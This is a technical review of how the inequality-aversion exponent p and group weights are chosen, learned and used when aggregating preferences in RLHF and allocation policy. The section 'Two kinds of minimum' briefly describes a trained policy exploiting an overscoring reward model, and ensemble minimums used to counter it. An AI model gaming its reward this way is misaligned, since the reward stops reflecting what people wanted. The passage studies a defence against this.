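Real decisions have some advantages over survey answers because officials have advisers, data and time, and must live with the consequences. Lockwood and Weinzierl argue that a tax as prominent and often debated as the American income tax is unlikely to serve only narrow interests. But past decisions also reflect the law, the budget and the political pressure of the time, as well as what officials believed would happen.

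This matters for the proposal by Pardeshi and colleagues to learn a good decision maker's welfare function and apply it to new cases. Suppose a health official has a p of −1 and so prefers utilities of (2, 2) for two equal-sized groups to (4, 1), but chooses (4, 1) because a court would have blocked the equal option. If the record lists both options, a learner will wrongly infer that p is above 0. A mistaken forecast can cause the same error. If the official chose the unequal option expecting it to produce (4, 2), and the researcher correctly recorded the actual result as (4, 1), the learner will again infer a p above 0.

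An AI system that imitates the official under the same legal limits may still predict the official's choices well. If those limits were removed, the official would switch to (2, 2), but the system would keep choosing (4, 1). The simulations with the food-donation data could not reveal this problem because the simulated decision maker had no constraints and made no forecasts.

The result also depends on which year's weights are used. With the weights from 2010, Lockwood and Weinzierl estimate that Americans would have given up 4.3 percent of three decades of economic growth for everyone's income to grow at the same rate. With the weights from 1980, the figure is three times as high. A designer who wanted to imitate American tax policy would have to decide which year's policy was better before any learning began, and that decision requires a view about inequality.

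More useful records would list only the options that officials could have chosen, along with the effects they expected at the time. NICE's new analyses come close, since they set out the expected gains for each fifth of the population before the committee decides, but two decisions are far too few to estimate p. Researchers could also give the same officials hypothetical choices without the constraints of office. An official who picks (2, 2) in the hypothetical case but chose (4, 1) in office was probably responding to something other than the welfare of the two groups.

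## What different values of the parameter do to trained policies

Surveys and past decisions can suggest a value of p, but a developer who wants a model to act on that value has to build it into training. In every training study described here, the designers chose the value of p or another rule themselves, so the studies can show how a given rule affects a policy but not which rule people want.

### Why p = 1 is easier to train

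Developers can combine single-objective policies by multiplication at p = 1 because of the form that the best policy takes. When training rewards high scores and penalises departures from the starting model, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If r is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into one factor per objective, and the policy for each objective supplies its factor.

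Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give response A, which scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and response B, which scores 2 for each. With β at 1, a policy trained only for helpfulness gives A 7.4 times as often as B, and a policy trained only for harmlessness gives B 2.7 times as often as A. An equal-weight combination of these two policies gives A 1.65 times as often as B, and so does a policy that maximises the average of the two scores.

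When p is 0, A and B have the same combined score, so the best policy gives them equally often. A developer can't work this out from the two single-objective policies, because each policy depends only on differences between scores on its own objective. If A scored (5, 2) and B scored (3, 3), both single-objective policies would stay the same, but the best policy at p = 0 would give A 1.18 times as often as B.

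The developer could instead compute the power mean of each response's rewards and train on the result. Xiong and Singh found one earlier method of this kind, which needs a new training run whenever p or the weights change.

### Turning a power mean into a series of weighted sums

Xiong and Singh avoid retraining by setting a target. The designer fixes p, the weights and a required score c, and the target set contains every list of average rewards whose power mean is at least c. The method seeks the policy whose average rewards, less the penalty for departing from the starting model, are closest to that set. If c is the highest achievable score, the closest policy is also the best one. The designer has to guess c, but a small error has a limited effect. With two objectives and p = minus infinity, the lowest reward falls short of the best possible by at most 2.4 times the error in c.

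The practical version of the method has four steps:

1. Combine the single-objective policies with equal weights.
2. Measure the combined policy's average reward on each objective.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set.
4. Turn the direction from the policy's rewards to that point into new weights, average them with those from earlier rounds, and combine the policies again.

Every round involves only a weighted sum, so the multiplication shortcut applies. Suppose a policy averages 3 on one objective and 1 on the other, the objectives have equal weight, and c is 2.5. The table shows the weights that step 4 produces before any averaging.

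| p | Nearest point in the target set | Weight on the better objective | Weight on the worse objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.5, 1.5) | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | (3.43, 1.82) | 35% | 65% |
| −1 | (3.35, 1.99) | 26% | 74% |
| −∞ | (3, 2.5) | 0% | 100% |

Lowering p shifts the weight toward whichever objective is doing worse. The final policy is still a product of the single-objective policies, so a designer using p = 1 could get the same policy by starting with different weights. Choosing p spares the designer from having to know those weights in advance.

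The method averages each objective's rewards before combining them, which can hide bad responses. A policy whose responses earn rewards of (4, 1) half the time and (1, 4) the other half averages (2.5, 2.5), so it scores 2.5 at every p. It beats a policy that always earns (2.2, 2.2), even though at p = 0 each of its responses scores only 2. If the second objective is harmlessness, half of the first policy's responses score only 1 on it. A designer who wants every response to be free of serious weaknesses would have to apply the power mean to each response separately.

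With several groups, training can either aim for the region where all their target sets overlap or minimise the malfare of the groups' distances from their targets. According to the proven bounds, the second option converges more slowly as its exponent rises. Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds when the exponent on the squared distances is 1, and 16 times as many when it is 2.

### What the method learns from annotators

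In the version of the method that collects data during training, annotators see two responses, name the objective on which the responses differ most, and say which response is better on that objective. Xiong and Singh assume that the chance of naming an objective is proportional to

e^(weight × difference in reward)

Suppose two responses differ by 2 points in helpfulness and 1 point in harmlessness. A group that weights the objectives equally will name helpfulness 62 percent of the time, while a group that puts 80 percent of the weight on harmlessness will name it 40 percent of the time. With enough answers, we can therefore infer a group's weights from how often it names each objective.

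The exponent p does not appear in this formula. A utilitarian group and an egalitarian group with the same weights would name the same objectives equally often, so no amount of this data would distinguish them.

### Experiments at p = 0.5 and minus infinity

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. They fixed both p and the weights, so the experiments did not test the procedure for learning weights. Three existing reward models scored the responses for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The method ran for seven rounds and estimated each policy's average rewards from 100 samples.

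The table shows how far the policies ended from the target at p = 0.5; smaller distances are better. The baseline is the better of two weighted-sum methods, one that multiplies the policies and one that averages the models' internal parameters.

| Weight on harmlessness | With helpfulness: projection | With helpfulness: baseline | With humour: projection | With humour: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
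| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.707 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.391 |

Projection did much better for most weights when the second objective was helpfulness. With humour, three of the five results were nearly identical, and in one of those the baseline was slightly ahead. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they used the stated weights throughout and did not aim at the p = 0.5 target. The third competing method, which trains directly on the power mean of each response's rewards, did far worse. This may be partly because the researchers measured distance using average rewards, which that method does not maximise.

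At p = minus infinity, projection had mixed results against MaxMin-RLHF, which also tries to raise the lowest reward. For harmlessness and helpfulness, projection reached average rewards of (0.03, 0.50), both higher than MaxMin-RLHF's (−0.14, 0.39). For harmlessness and humour, projection reached (1.10, 1.30) and MaxMin-RLHF reached (1.53, 1.15), so MaxMin-RLHF did better by the egalitarian standard both methods were meant to serve, with a lowest reward of 1.15 compared with 1.10.

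Two other experiments gave one group a p of 0.5 and another a p of minus infinity. With harmlessness and humour, a variant of MaxMin-RLHF ended closer to the joint target than projection did at two of the five weightings (0.43 against 0.71, and 0.21 against 0.41). With harmlessness and helpfulness, it was closer at one. However, the groups did not conflict in this second experiment. The group with a p of minus infinity required only that no reward be negative, and the other group's target set already excluded negative rewards. Projection's distances were therefore within 0.001 of those in the single-group experiment.

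Xiong and Singh's experiments indicate that projection can usually get closer to a given target than methods with fixed weights. Xiong and Singh do not report the average rewards of one model at several values of p, so the experiments don't show how much helpfulness a model loses as p falls from 1 to minus infinity.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the egalitarian choice

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced the egalitarian rule to RLHF in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They took the rule, which amounts to fixing p at minus infinity, from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, and did not ask annotators whether they agreed with it.

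The argument starts from a proof that a policy trained with a single reward model must fall short of what is best for a group by at least some amount, which grows with the difference between that group's preferences and everyone else's. The bound weights the difference from each other group by that other group's size, so a small group with unusual preferences does worst.

The remedy first sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting the models. At each training step, it then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy for that group alone. Which group is lowest depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

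In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. With a single reward model, the trained policy wrote positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original model, judged first by the majority's preferences and then by the minority's. The ratios are of majority to minority annotators in the training data.

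| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With a single reward model and a 10:1 majority, the minority was worse off than with the original model. MaxMin-RLHF prevented this and left the majority almost as well off. The abstract reports that the minority's win rate rose by over 33 percent, which matches the first pair at 10:1, where it rose from 45.1 to 60.0. For the other two pairs, the increases were 22 and 23 percent.

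These comparisons probably overstate the benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe training MaxMin-RLHF on an even mix of annotators, so the fairest comparison seems to be with the 1:1 column, where the minority gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so a gain of 2 points is about one prompt.

MaxMin-RLHF also gives each group its own reward model at the same time as it sets p to minus infinity. A policy that maximised the plain average of the two groups' rewards might have helped the minority nearly as much, because each group would have had half the weight regardless of its size. Without a comparison to such a policy, we can't tell how much of the gain came from p.

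### Weights that follow past scores

More recent work changes the groups' weights during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested an early version of a rule for doing this, and *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) developed it further. In their federated set-up, each group keeps its preference data to itself and sends the developer only scores for the model's responses. The groups are countries in one dataset and American demographic groups in the other. The model predicts how people answer survey questions, and each group's score, from 0 to 1, measures how close the prediction is to that group's estimated answers.

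The rule keeps a running average of each group's scores. After each round, it sets the new average to 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the group's score in that round. A group with average h then gets a weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/T), where T is 0.1. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27 and 73 percent.

A fairness index determines when the rule applies. For each question, the index is

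1 / (1 + (standard deviation / average)²)

over the groups' scores, and the final figure is the average over all questions. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.98. When the index reaches a threshold, training switches to the plain average. The index measures only how similar the scores are, so a model that served every group equally badly would get a perfect 1.

In the 2025 evaluation, Srewa and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9. For two of the scoring methods, the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive weights were probably never used. The adaptive rule and the plain average did produce almost identical results with those methods. On a ranking task, the adaptive rule produced a higher index than the plain average (0.95 versus 0.92) and a higher average score (0.61 versus 0.58). The paper's text also gives 0.61 as the worst-served group's score,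 but the results table lists 0.45, slightly below that group's 0.47 under the plain average.

The 2026 version raised the threshold to 0.99, which kept the adaptive weights in use for most of training. The table shows some of the results, with the average score first and the lowest group's score second.

| Task and model | Plain average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, predicting shares, Gemma 2 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
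| Countries, predicting shares, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, ranking answers, Gemma 2 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| American groups, ranking answers, Gemma 2 2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| American groups, ranking answers, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| American groups, ranking answers, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

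The adaptive rule did best on both measures for countries. The worst-served group's largest gain over the plain average was 28 percent, shown in the third row. For American groups, the ranking results were mixed. Gemma's average score was highest under the plain average, and training on the minimum was better for the worst-served group with Llama and Qwen. For Gemma and Qwen, that group scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning than after any version of it. When the smallest model, Qwen, predicted shares for American groups, training on the minimum also gave a higher average score than the adaptive rule, 0.823 against 0.780.

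Training on the minimum often fails to produce the highest minimum. One reason, which Srewa and colleagues point out, is that it discards every group's score except the lowest. Another is that training takes the minimum separately for each question, while the evaluation averages each group's scores over all questions and then takes the lowest average. If France scores badly on one question and Nigeria on the next, the training reward is low for both questions even though the two countries do equally well overall. Setting p to minus infinity therefore means different things depending on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging.

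### Why adapting to scores is not learning from people

The adaptive rule of Srewa and colleagues weights groups automatically, but the designer still has to set one number by hand, the temperature T, as in the earlier method they contrast it with. A group that trails another by 0.1 gets 2.7 times the other's weight when T is 0.1, 7.4 times when T is 0.05, and 1.1 times when T is 1. The researchers set T to 0.1 in every experiment and left other values to future work.

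The temperature in effect measures inequality aversion. Under a Kolm-Pollak welfare function, a tiny gain to a group with utility u counts in proportion to e^(−γu). The adaptive weights have this form, with γ = 1/T = 10, though another step in the formula that combines the scores changes them slightly. For groups with utilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a power mean would need a p of about −6.5 to favour the lower group as strongly.

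The weights change during training, but the attitude to inequality they reflect stays fixed. The scores show which group is behind, but not how much people would sacrifice elsewhere to help that group catch up. If everyone surveyed stopped caring about inequality but kept their other opinions, training would proceed exactly as before.

### From human comparisons to a heart transplant policy

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), human judgements determine what the final policy maximises. Participants compared the results of whole allocation systems, rather than choosing which of two patients should get an organ, as in earlier studies. The results covered six measures: life-years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the overall transplant rate, the transplant rates of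 socio-economically and of biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel. In one question, the second option added 0.7 life-years per donor and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but gave 55 fewer transplants a year to socio-economically disadvantaged patients than the first.

The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures. Their algorithm uses up to 30 questions to narrow the range of possible weights, then switches to a slower search that is certain to converge if the answers contain no errors. The 26 participants, all from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded people who gave up early.

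The average weights across participants were 0.37 for life-years and 0.28 for waiting-list survival. The transplant rates of the two disadvantaged groups had average weights of about 0.1 each, though individuals disagreed widely. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate the best allocations possible with perfect foresight in early 2019, and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019.

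| Policy | Life-years per donor | Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | Utility as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 0.66 |
| Most life-years first | 10.21 | 60.8% | 0.92 |
| Optimised for the learned weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 0.95 |

The last column shows what the researchers call the competitive ratio, a share that compares each policy with perfect foresight. Most of the improvement over current policy came from giving hearts to the patients who would gain the most life-years, which requires no survey. Optimising for the participants' weights raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95, mainly by giving disadvantaged patients more transplants in exchange for slightly fewer life-years. The ratios depend on the values of 26 academics, and patients or surgeons might rate current policy differently.

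The study fixed p at 1 twice, by adding up the six measures and by averaging the participants' weights. As a result, raising the transplant rate of disadvantaged patients from 20 to 30 percent counts as much as raising it from 60 to 70 percent. With p below 1, the first improvement would count for more.

The researchers checked whether a weighted sum was too simple. It predicted 76 percent of each participant's answers to ten further questions, or 80 percent excluding those that participants called too close to call. Language models that had read the participants' answers and explanations did no better. Among the 13 people who gave explanations, the weighted sum predicted 82 percent of answers and the best language model 79 percent, a difference of four answers out of 130. This is only weak evidence for p = 1, because a general-purpose predictor can miss a pattern that a power mean would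 capture. Refitting the roughly 1,000 original answers with p as an extra unknown would test this more directly and need no new participants.

### Learned rewards with a fixed rule

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of trade-off until after training. The system learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons and trains several policies at once, each maximising a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. The weights start spread out and shift during training to cover the available compromises, but the teachers' feedback never affects the weights. Each person then chooses a policy from the set. This removes the need to fix p during training, but if everyone must share one policy, somebody still has to choose between the compromises.

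In four simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a robot arm, the set of policies came closer to the best achievable results than a single policy that maximised the teachers' average reward. It also did better than FPbRL, a method that combines learned rewards with an ordered weighted average that its designers fix in advance. But the comparison favours LEMUR, because Adikari and colleagues judged each method by the best result it offered each teacher. LEMUR could satisfy each teacher with a different policy, while the competing methods had to satisfy both with the same one. The teachers in the main tests were computer programs. In a small trial with people, two of the researchers gave 200 comparisons each.

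None of the systems described here learns p from human comparisons and then trains a policy with it. Pardeshi et al. and Becquey et al. developed ways to estimate p but trained no policies. Xiong and Singh's method can train a policy with any p up to 1, but someone has to supply the value. The same method could use an estimated p, provided that respondents judged outcomes on the same scale as the reward models, since the value of p depends on the scale.

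## Acting on a parameter that may be wrong

An estimate of p can be wrong because respondents made mistakes, the comparisons missed part of the range, or the researcher measured utility on an unsuitable scale. How much the error matters depends on the policies available.

### When an error changes the decision

Suppose a designer must choose one of three policies for two equal groups. Policy A gives the groups utilities of 9 and 1, policy B gives them 6 and 3, and policy C gives both 4. A has the highest power mean if p is above about 0.7, B if p is between −1 and about 0.7, and C if p is below −1. The table shows how far each policy's score falls short of the best available score.

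| True p | Best policy | Loss from A | Loss from B | Loss from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | B | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| 0 | B | 29% | 0 | 6% |
| −1 | B or C | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | C | 69% | 9% | 0 |
| −∞ | C | 75% | 25% | 0 |

A designer who believes that p is −0.9 when it is really 0.6 still chooses B and loses nothing. One who believes that p is 0.75 when it is really 0.65 chooses A instead of B, but loses only about 2 percent, because the two scores are almost equal near the switching point. Large losses come from large errors, such as assuming that p is 1 when it is really −1, which leads the designer to choose A and lose 55 percent.

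A small loss of welfare can still mean a big change for the people affected. Near p = 0.7, A and B are about equally good overall, but the second group gets 1 under A and 3 under B. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that small changes in p sometimes lead to dramatically different policies. They also prove that if a designer uses the best policy for one p when the true p is higher, the loss is at most a constant times the difference between the two values. The constant is too large to be useful here. For a single decision with utilities between 1 and 9, it is about 178, so the bound for an error of 0.1 is 17.8, which is more than any policy's score. The actual loss from choosing B because p seems to be 0.65, when it is really 0.75, is 0.08.

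The spread of utilities gives a better idea of how much p matters. When the spread is moderate, the power mean is roughly

average − (1 − p)/2 × variance / average

For B, the average is 4.5 and the variance 2.25, so each unit of p changes the score by about 0.25. C's score does not depend on p. Errors in the weights likewise have no effect if everyone is equally satisfied, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. They had language models score travel plans for groups of two to eight people. When they reworded a plan without changing its content, the judging model gave the travellers different weights. This moved the score by an average of 3 percent of its standard deviation with two travellers and 14 percent with eight.

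A designer who already knows the options can skip most of the search for p. In the example, a respondent only has to compare A with B and B with C. These two answers identify the best policy by the respondent's own standard.

### Why a low p needs better data

Errors in the utilities can matter more than errors in p. The table shows how much a small error in one group's utility changes the score of (9, 1), per unit of error.

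| p | Error in the worse-off group's utility | Error in the better-off group's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| −∞ | 1 | 0 |

At p = −1, an error about the worse-off group matters 81 times as much as the same error about the better-off group. The worse-off group is often a small minority, so there is often less data about it.

However, lowering p does not always increase sensitivity. When the worse-off group's utility is close to zero, a tiny error in it can change the welfare estimate by any multiple of the error's size if p is at least 0 but less than 1, but not if p is negative. Accordingly, Cousins proves that welfare estimates are unstable for p from 0 up to 1, but not for the minimum. For two equal groups whose members have a utility of either 0 or 1, estimating Nash welfare to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence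 can take about 7,500 observations of the worse-off group. Estimating that group's own average to the same precision takes only a few hundred when the average is close to zero.

Another weakness of the minimum is that errors do not cancel out. Suppose one option gives ten groups a utility of 4 each, and another gives one group 3 and the rest 6. An egalitarian should choose the first. Suppose also that every estimate is off by 1, upward or downward at random. The first option's estimated minimum is almost always 3, because at least one of the ten estimates is nearly certain to be too low. The second option's estimated minimum is 2 or 4 with equal probability, so the egalitarian chooses wrongly about half the time. A utilitarian using the same estimates would almost always choose correctly, because the errors largely cancel in an average.

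For malfare, Cousins gives one guarantee that covers every exponent from 1 to infinity. With two groups and losses between 0 and 1, about 880 observations per group keep the error below 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee applies only to a model chosen in advance, because training searches through many models and can find one that looks fair only on the training data.

Cousins observed this when training classifiers to predict whether Americans earned over $50,000 a year. As the malfare exponent rose from 1 to 32, accuracy first improved mainly for Black people, who made up 9.6 percent of the data, and then for Native Americans, who made up 1 percent. The more egalitarian objectives generally improved results on new data for these groups too, but by less than in training, and this gap widened as the exponent rose.

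One remedy is to collect more data where the score is most sensitive. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that limited data can make a planner implement welfare weights other than the intended ones, and recommends more observations for groups that matter more to the objective and whose data vary more. When p is low, this is often the worst-off group.

### Two kinds of minimum

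Developers also use a minimum to protect against errors in reward models, a purpose unrelated to fairness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models for the same objective. A policy that maximises their average score can exploit a single model that scores some responses too highly. Maximising the lowest score protects against this as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same idea to direct preference optimisation.

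A minimum over groups does not give this protection, because each group may have only one reward model. If the model for the second group mistakenly scores A at 5 instead of 1, A appears to give (9, 5), and an egalitarian prefers it to C. To guard against measurement error, the designer could train several models for each group and take the lowest score within each group. The designer could then combine the groups' scores using the chosen p, which reflects a view about fairness.

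### When a low p is worth the risk

The main practical argument for a low p is that an average can hide a serious failure. If the two numbers are helpfulness and harmlessness, a utilitarian score ranks A first even though A's harmlessness is only 1. Any p below 0.7 avoids this ranking.

The value of this protection depends on the size of the gap between groups relative to the measurement error. If the designer can estimate utilities to within 0.5, the second group clearly does badly under A, and a low p addresses a real problem. If estimates can be wrong by 2, the difference between 3 and 4 for the second group under B and C means little, and an egalitarian choice between B and C would mostly reflect measurement error. An intermediate p is then safer, unless a very low utility would mean irreversible harm. In that case, it may be worth giving up some average welfare to guard against the danger,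 even if it turns out not to exist.

A floor is an alternative to a low p. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set level. The designer in the example chooses B with a floor of 2 and C with a floor of 3.5. Setting the floor as high as possible gives the egalitarian rule. Most people find a floor easier to discuss than an exponent, but a floor still requires a meaningful utility scale.

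One study tested floors on individual welfare, using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Under both the utilitarian rule and ordinary RLHF, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people, so errors in estimating their preferences could change the model for everyone.

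### How many questions an assistant should ask

The value of p can also affect product decisions that don't seem to be about fairness. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies an assistant that can ask about a user's preferences before producing an answer. Each question takes the user's time, but without questions the assistant guesses what most people would want, which is bad for users with unusual tastes.

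They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which two kinds each person liked best. A user's utility was 10, minus 0.3 for every question and 1 for every wrong guess.

| Inequality aversion | p | Best number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | −4 | 9 |
| 10 | −9 | 10 |

Four questions give the highest average utility but leave some users badly served. Ten questions give everybody exactly 7. A designer who is unsure whether p is −4 or −9 can ask nine or ten questions without much concern. Uncertainty between 1 and −4 matters more, because the best number of questions differs considerably between those two values.

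Greater concern for the worst-off can reduce the number of questions an assistant should ask. In the theoretical model of Park and colleagues, asking a question lowers a user's utility as much as a wrong guess does. The best number of questions can then rise with inequality aversion at first and later fall back to zero. If every guess for a user is wrong, each question prevents one wrong guess but lowers utility by the same amount, so this user's utility is zero however many questions the assistant asks. If each question instead lowered utility by 0.3, it would leave the same user 0.7 better off, so an egalitarian designer should have the assistant ask all ten questions.

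### Choosing without knowing p

A designer who can't determine p could average each policy's score over the plausible values. Suppose p is either 1 or minus infinity. A has the highest average score if the probability of p = 1 is above 80 percent, B if it is between 67 and 80 percent, and C if it is below 67 percent. Using only the more likely value would select A at any probability above 50 percent, even though A gives the second group a utility of only 1. Averaging assumes that a point of welfare means the same at every p. This is fairly reasonable for the power mean, because its score is always the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. Someone with a firm view about p may still reject the assumption.

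Guarding against the worst plausible score is of limited use because a power mean never rises as p falls, so the worst score always occurs at the lowest plausible p. If p = minus infinity is plausible, however unlikely, the rule becomes egalitarian.

Minimising the largest possible loss is a better way to be cautious. If p could be anywhere from −3 to 1, B loses at most 10 percent, compared with 20 for C and 69 for A. If p could be anything up to 1, C is slightly safer, losing at most 20 percent compared with 25 for B.

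Uncertainty about weights raises the same choice between the average and the worst case. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to follow weights stated in its prompt, such as 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful. Training on a fixed mix of weights can leave the model performing poorly on the hardest combinations, so their method trains more on the weights where the model currently performs worst. It produced the best range of trade-offs on most tasks. But it selects weights by how low the reward is, not by how much the reward could be raised, so it can focus training on combinations where no model could do well.

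### Keeping a small set of policies

The designer can also postpone choosing p. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that building one set of weights into a model during training loses the value of being able to choose later. Keeping a policy for every p would be impractical, but a few policies can cover the whole range. In the three-policy example, the better of A and C achieves at least 91 percent of the best score at every p up to 1.

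Kim and colleagues call such a set a portfolio and give an algorithm for building one. For a target of 90 percent, it works as follows:

1. Start at a p so low that the score is at most 11 percent above the minimum. For two equal groups, this is about −6.6. The best policy there is good enough for every lower p.
2. Search upward for a higher p up to which this policy still achieves 90 percent of the best score.
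3. Find the best policy at that new p, add it to the set, and repeat until p reaches 1.

The proven limit on the portfolio's size grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest rewards, and does not depend on the number of groups. Raising the target from 90 to 99 percent makes the limit about ten times as large.

Portfolios can be very small in practice. In a simulation of disaster aid for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, two policies achieved 90 percent of the best score across the tested values of p, and four achieved 99.8 percent. For a maternal health programme in India choosing which women its health workers should call, a single policy achieved 92 percent. Learning p more precisely could improve that programme's welfare by at most about 9 percent, so it would make sense to build a portfolio before paying for a survey about p.

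These experiments selected policies from existing sets, which leaves out much of the computation involved. Finding the four disaster policies took 43 optimisations, and for a large model each one could be a full training run. A method that starts at the two ends of the range and needs less computation reached 92 percent with two optimisations.

Weights are harder to cover than p because there are more of them. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build portfolios of language models for weighted sums of objectives, and their upper bound on portfolio size grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They also note that the guarantees for power means do not carry over directly to language models, whose training penalises moving away from the starting model.

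Whoever picks a shared policy from the portfolio can compare what each one does for each group instead of choosing an exponent.

### Annotators who misreport

People who know that their answers will set p may answer strategically. Suppose three annotators have values of p of −1.5, 0 and 0.5, and the designer uses the average. The average is −0.33, so the designer chooses B. The first annotator prefers C, and can get it by answering as if their p were −5, which lowers the average to −1.5. The designer could not detect this from the answers, because the first annotator's answers would all fit a single p.

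The median prevents this kind of exaggeration. It is 0 whether the first annotator reports −1.5 or −5, and reporting a value above 0 could only move the result further from what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin that a median rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying, under certain conditions. The main one is that people like a result less the further it is from their own favourite.

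However, a strategyproof rule does not remove self-interest. Members of the first group get 9 under A, so they could still answer as if p were 1, unless the questions are about groups they do not belong to.

Annotators can also misreport their utilities, and the value of p affects how they do so. Under the egalitarian rule, a group can benefit by seeming badly off. The first group prefers B to C, and if it claims that C would give it a utility of only 2, C's minimum utility appears to be 2 and the designer chooses B. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated.

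Under the utilitarian rule, annotators can gain by exaggerating their preferences. In one of the paper's examples, one annotator cares only about a response's first feature and another only about its second. A response with 0.5 of each feature gives both annotators 0.5, and another response gives the first annotator 0.75 and the second nothing. The first response should win because its total is higher. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other annotator likes it, their views on that feature cancel out and the second response wins.

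Preventing such behaviour completely can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k annotators can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their method takes the median of annotators' estimated preferences for each feature and evaluates policies cautiously. An annotator can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain halves when everyone provides four times as many comparisons. The guarantee requires that policies can vary each feature independently.

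Wojtowicz and colleagues show that deciding each question by a vote, or by letting a randomly chosen person decide, is fully strategyproof when utilities are linear in known features. These rules are strategyproof because they ignore how strongly people feel, but this also means that the loss of welfare has no limit in theory. In four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and moral dilemmas, the loss from letting a random person decide was limited. But a power mean depends on the strength of people's preferences, so a designer who uses these rules can't also apply a chosen p.

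Another option is to pay annotators for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give honest workers more influence or more money over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that pay for honest answers when nobody can observe the right one. Nobody can observe the right value of p either, but a payment would have to outweigh what the annotator stands to gain from the policy.
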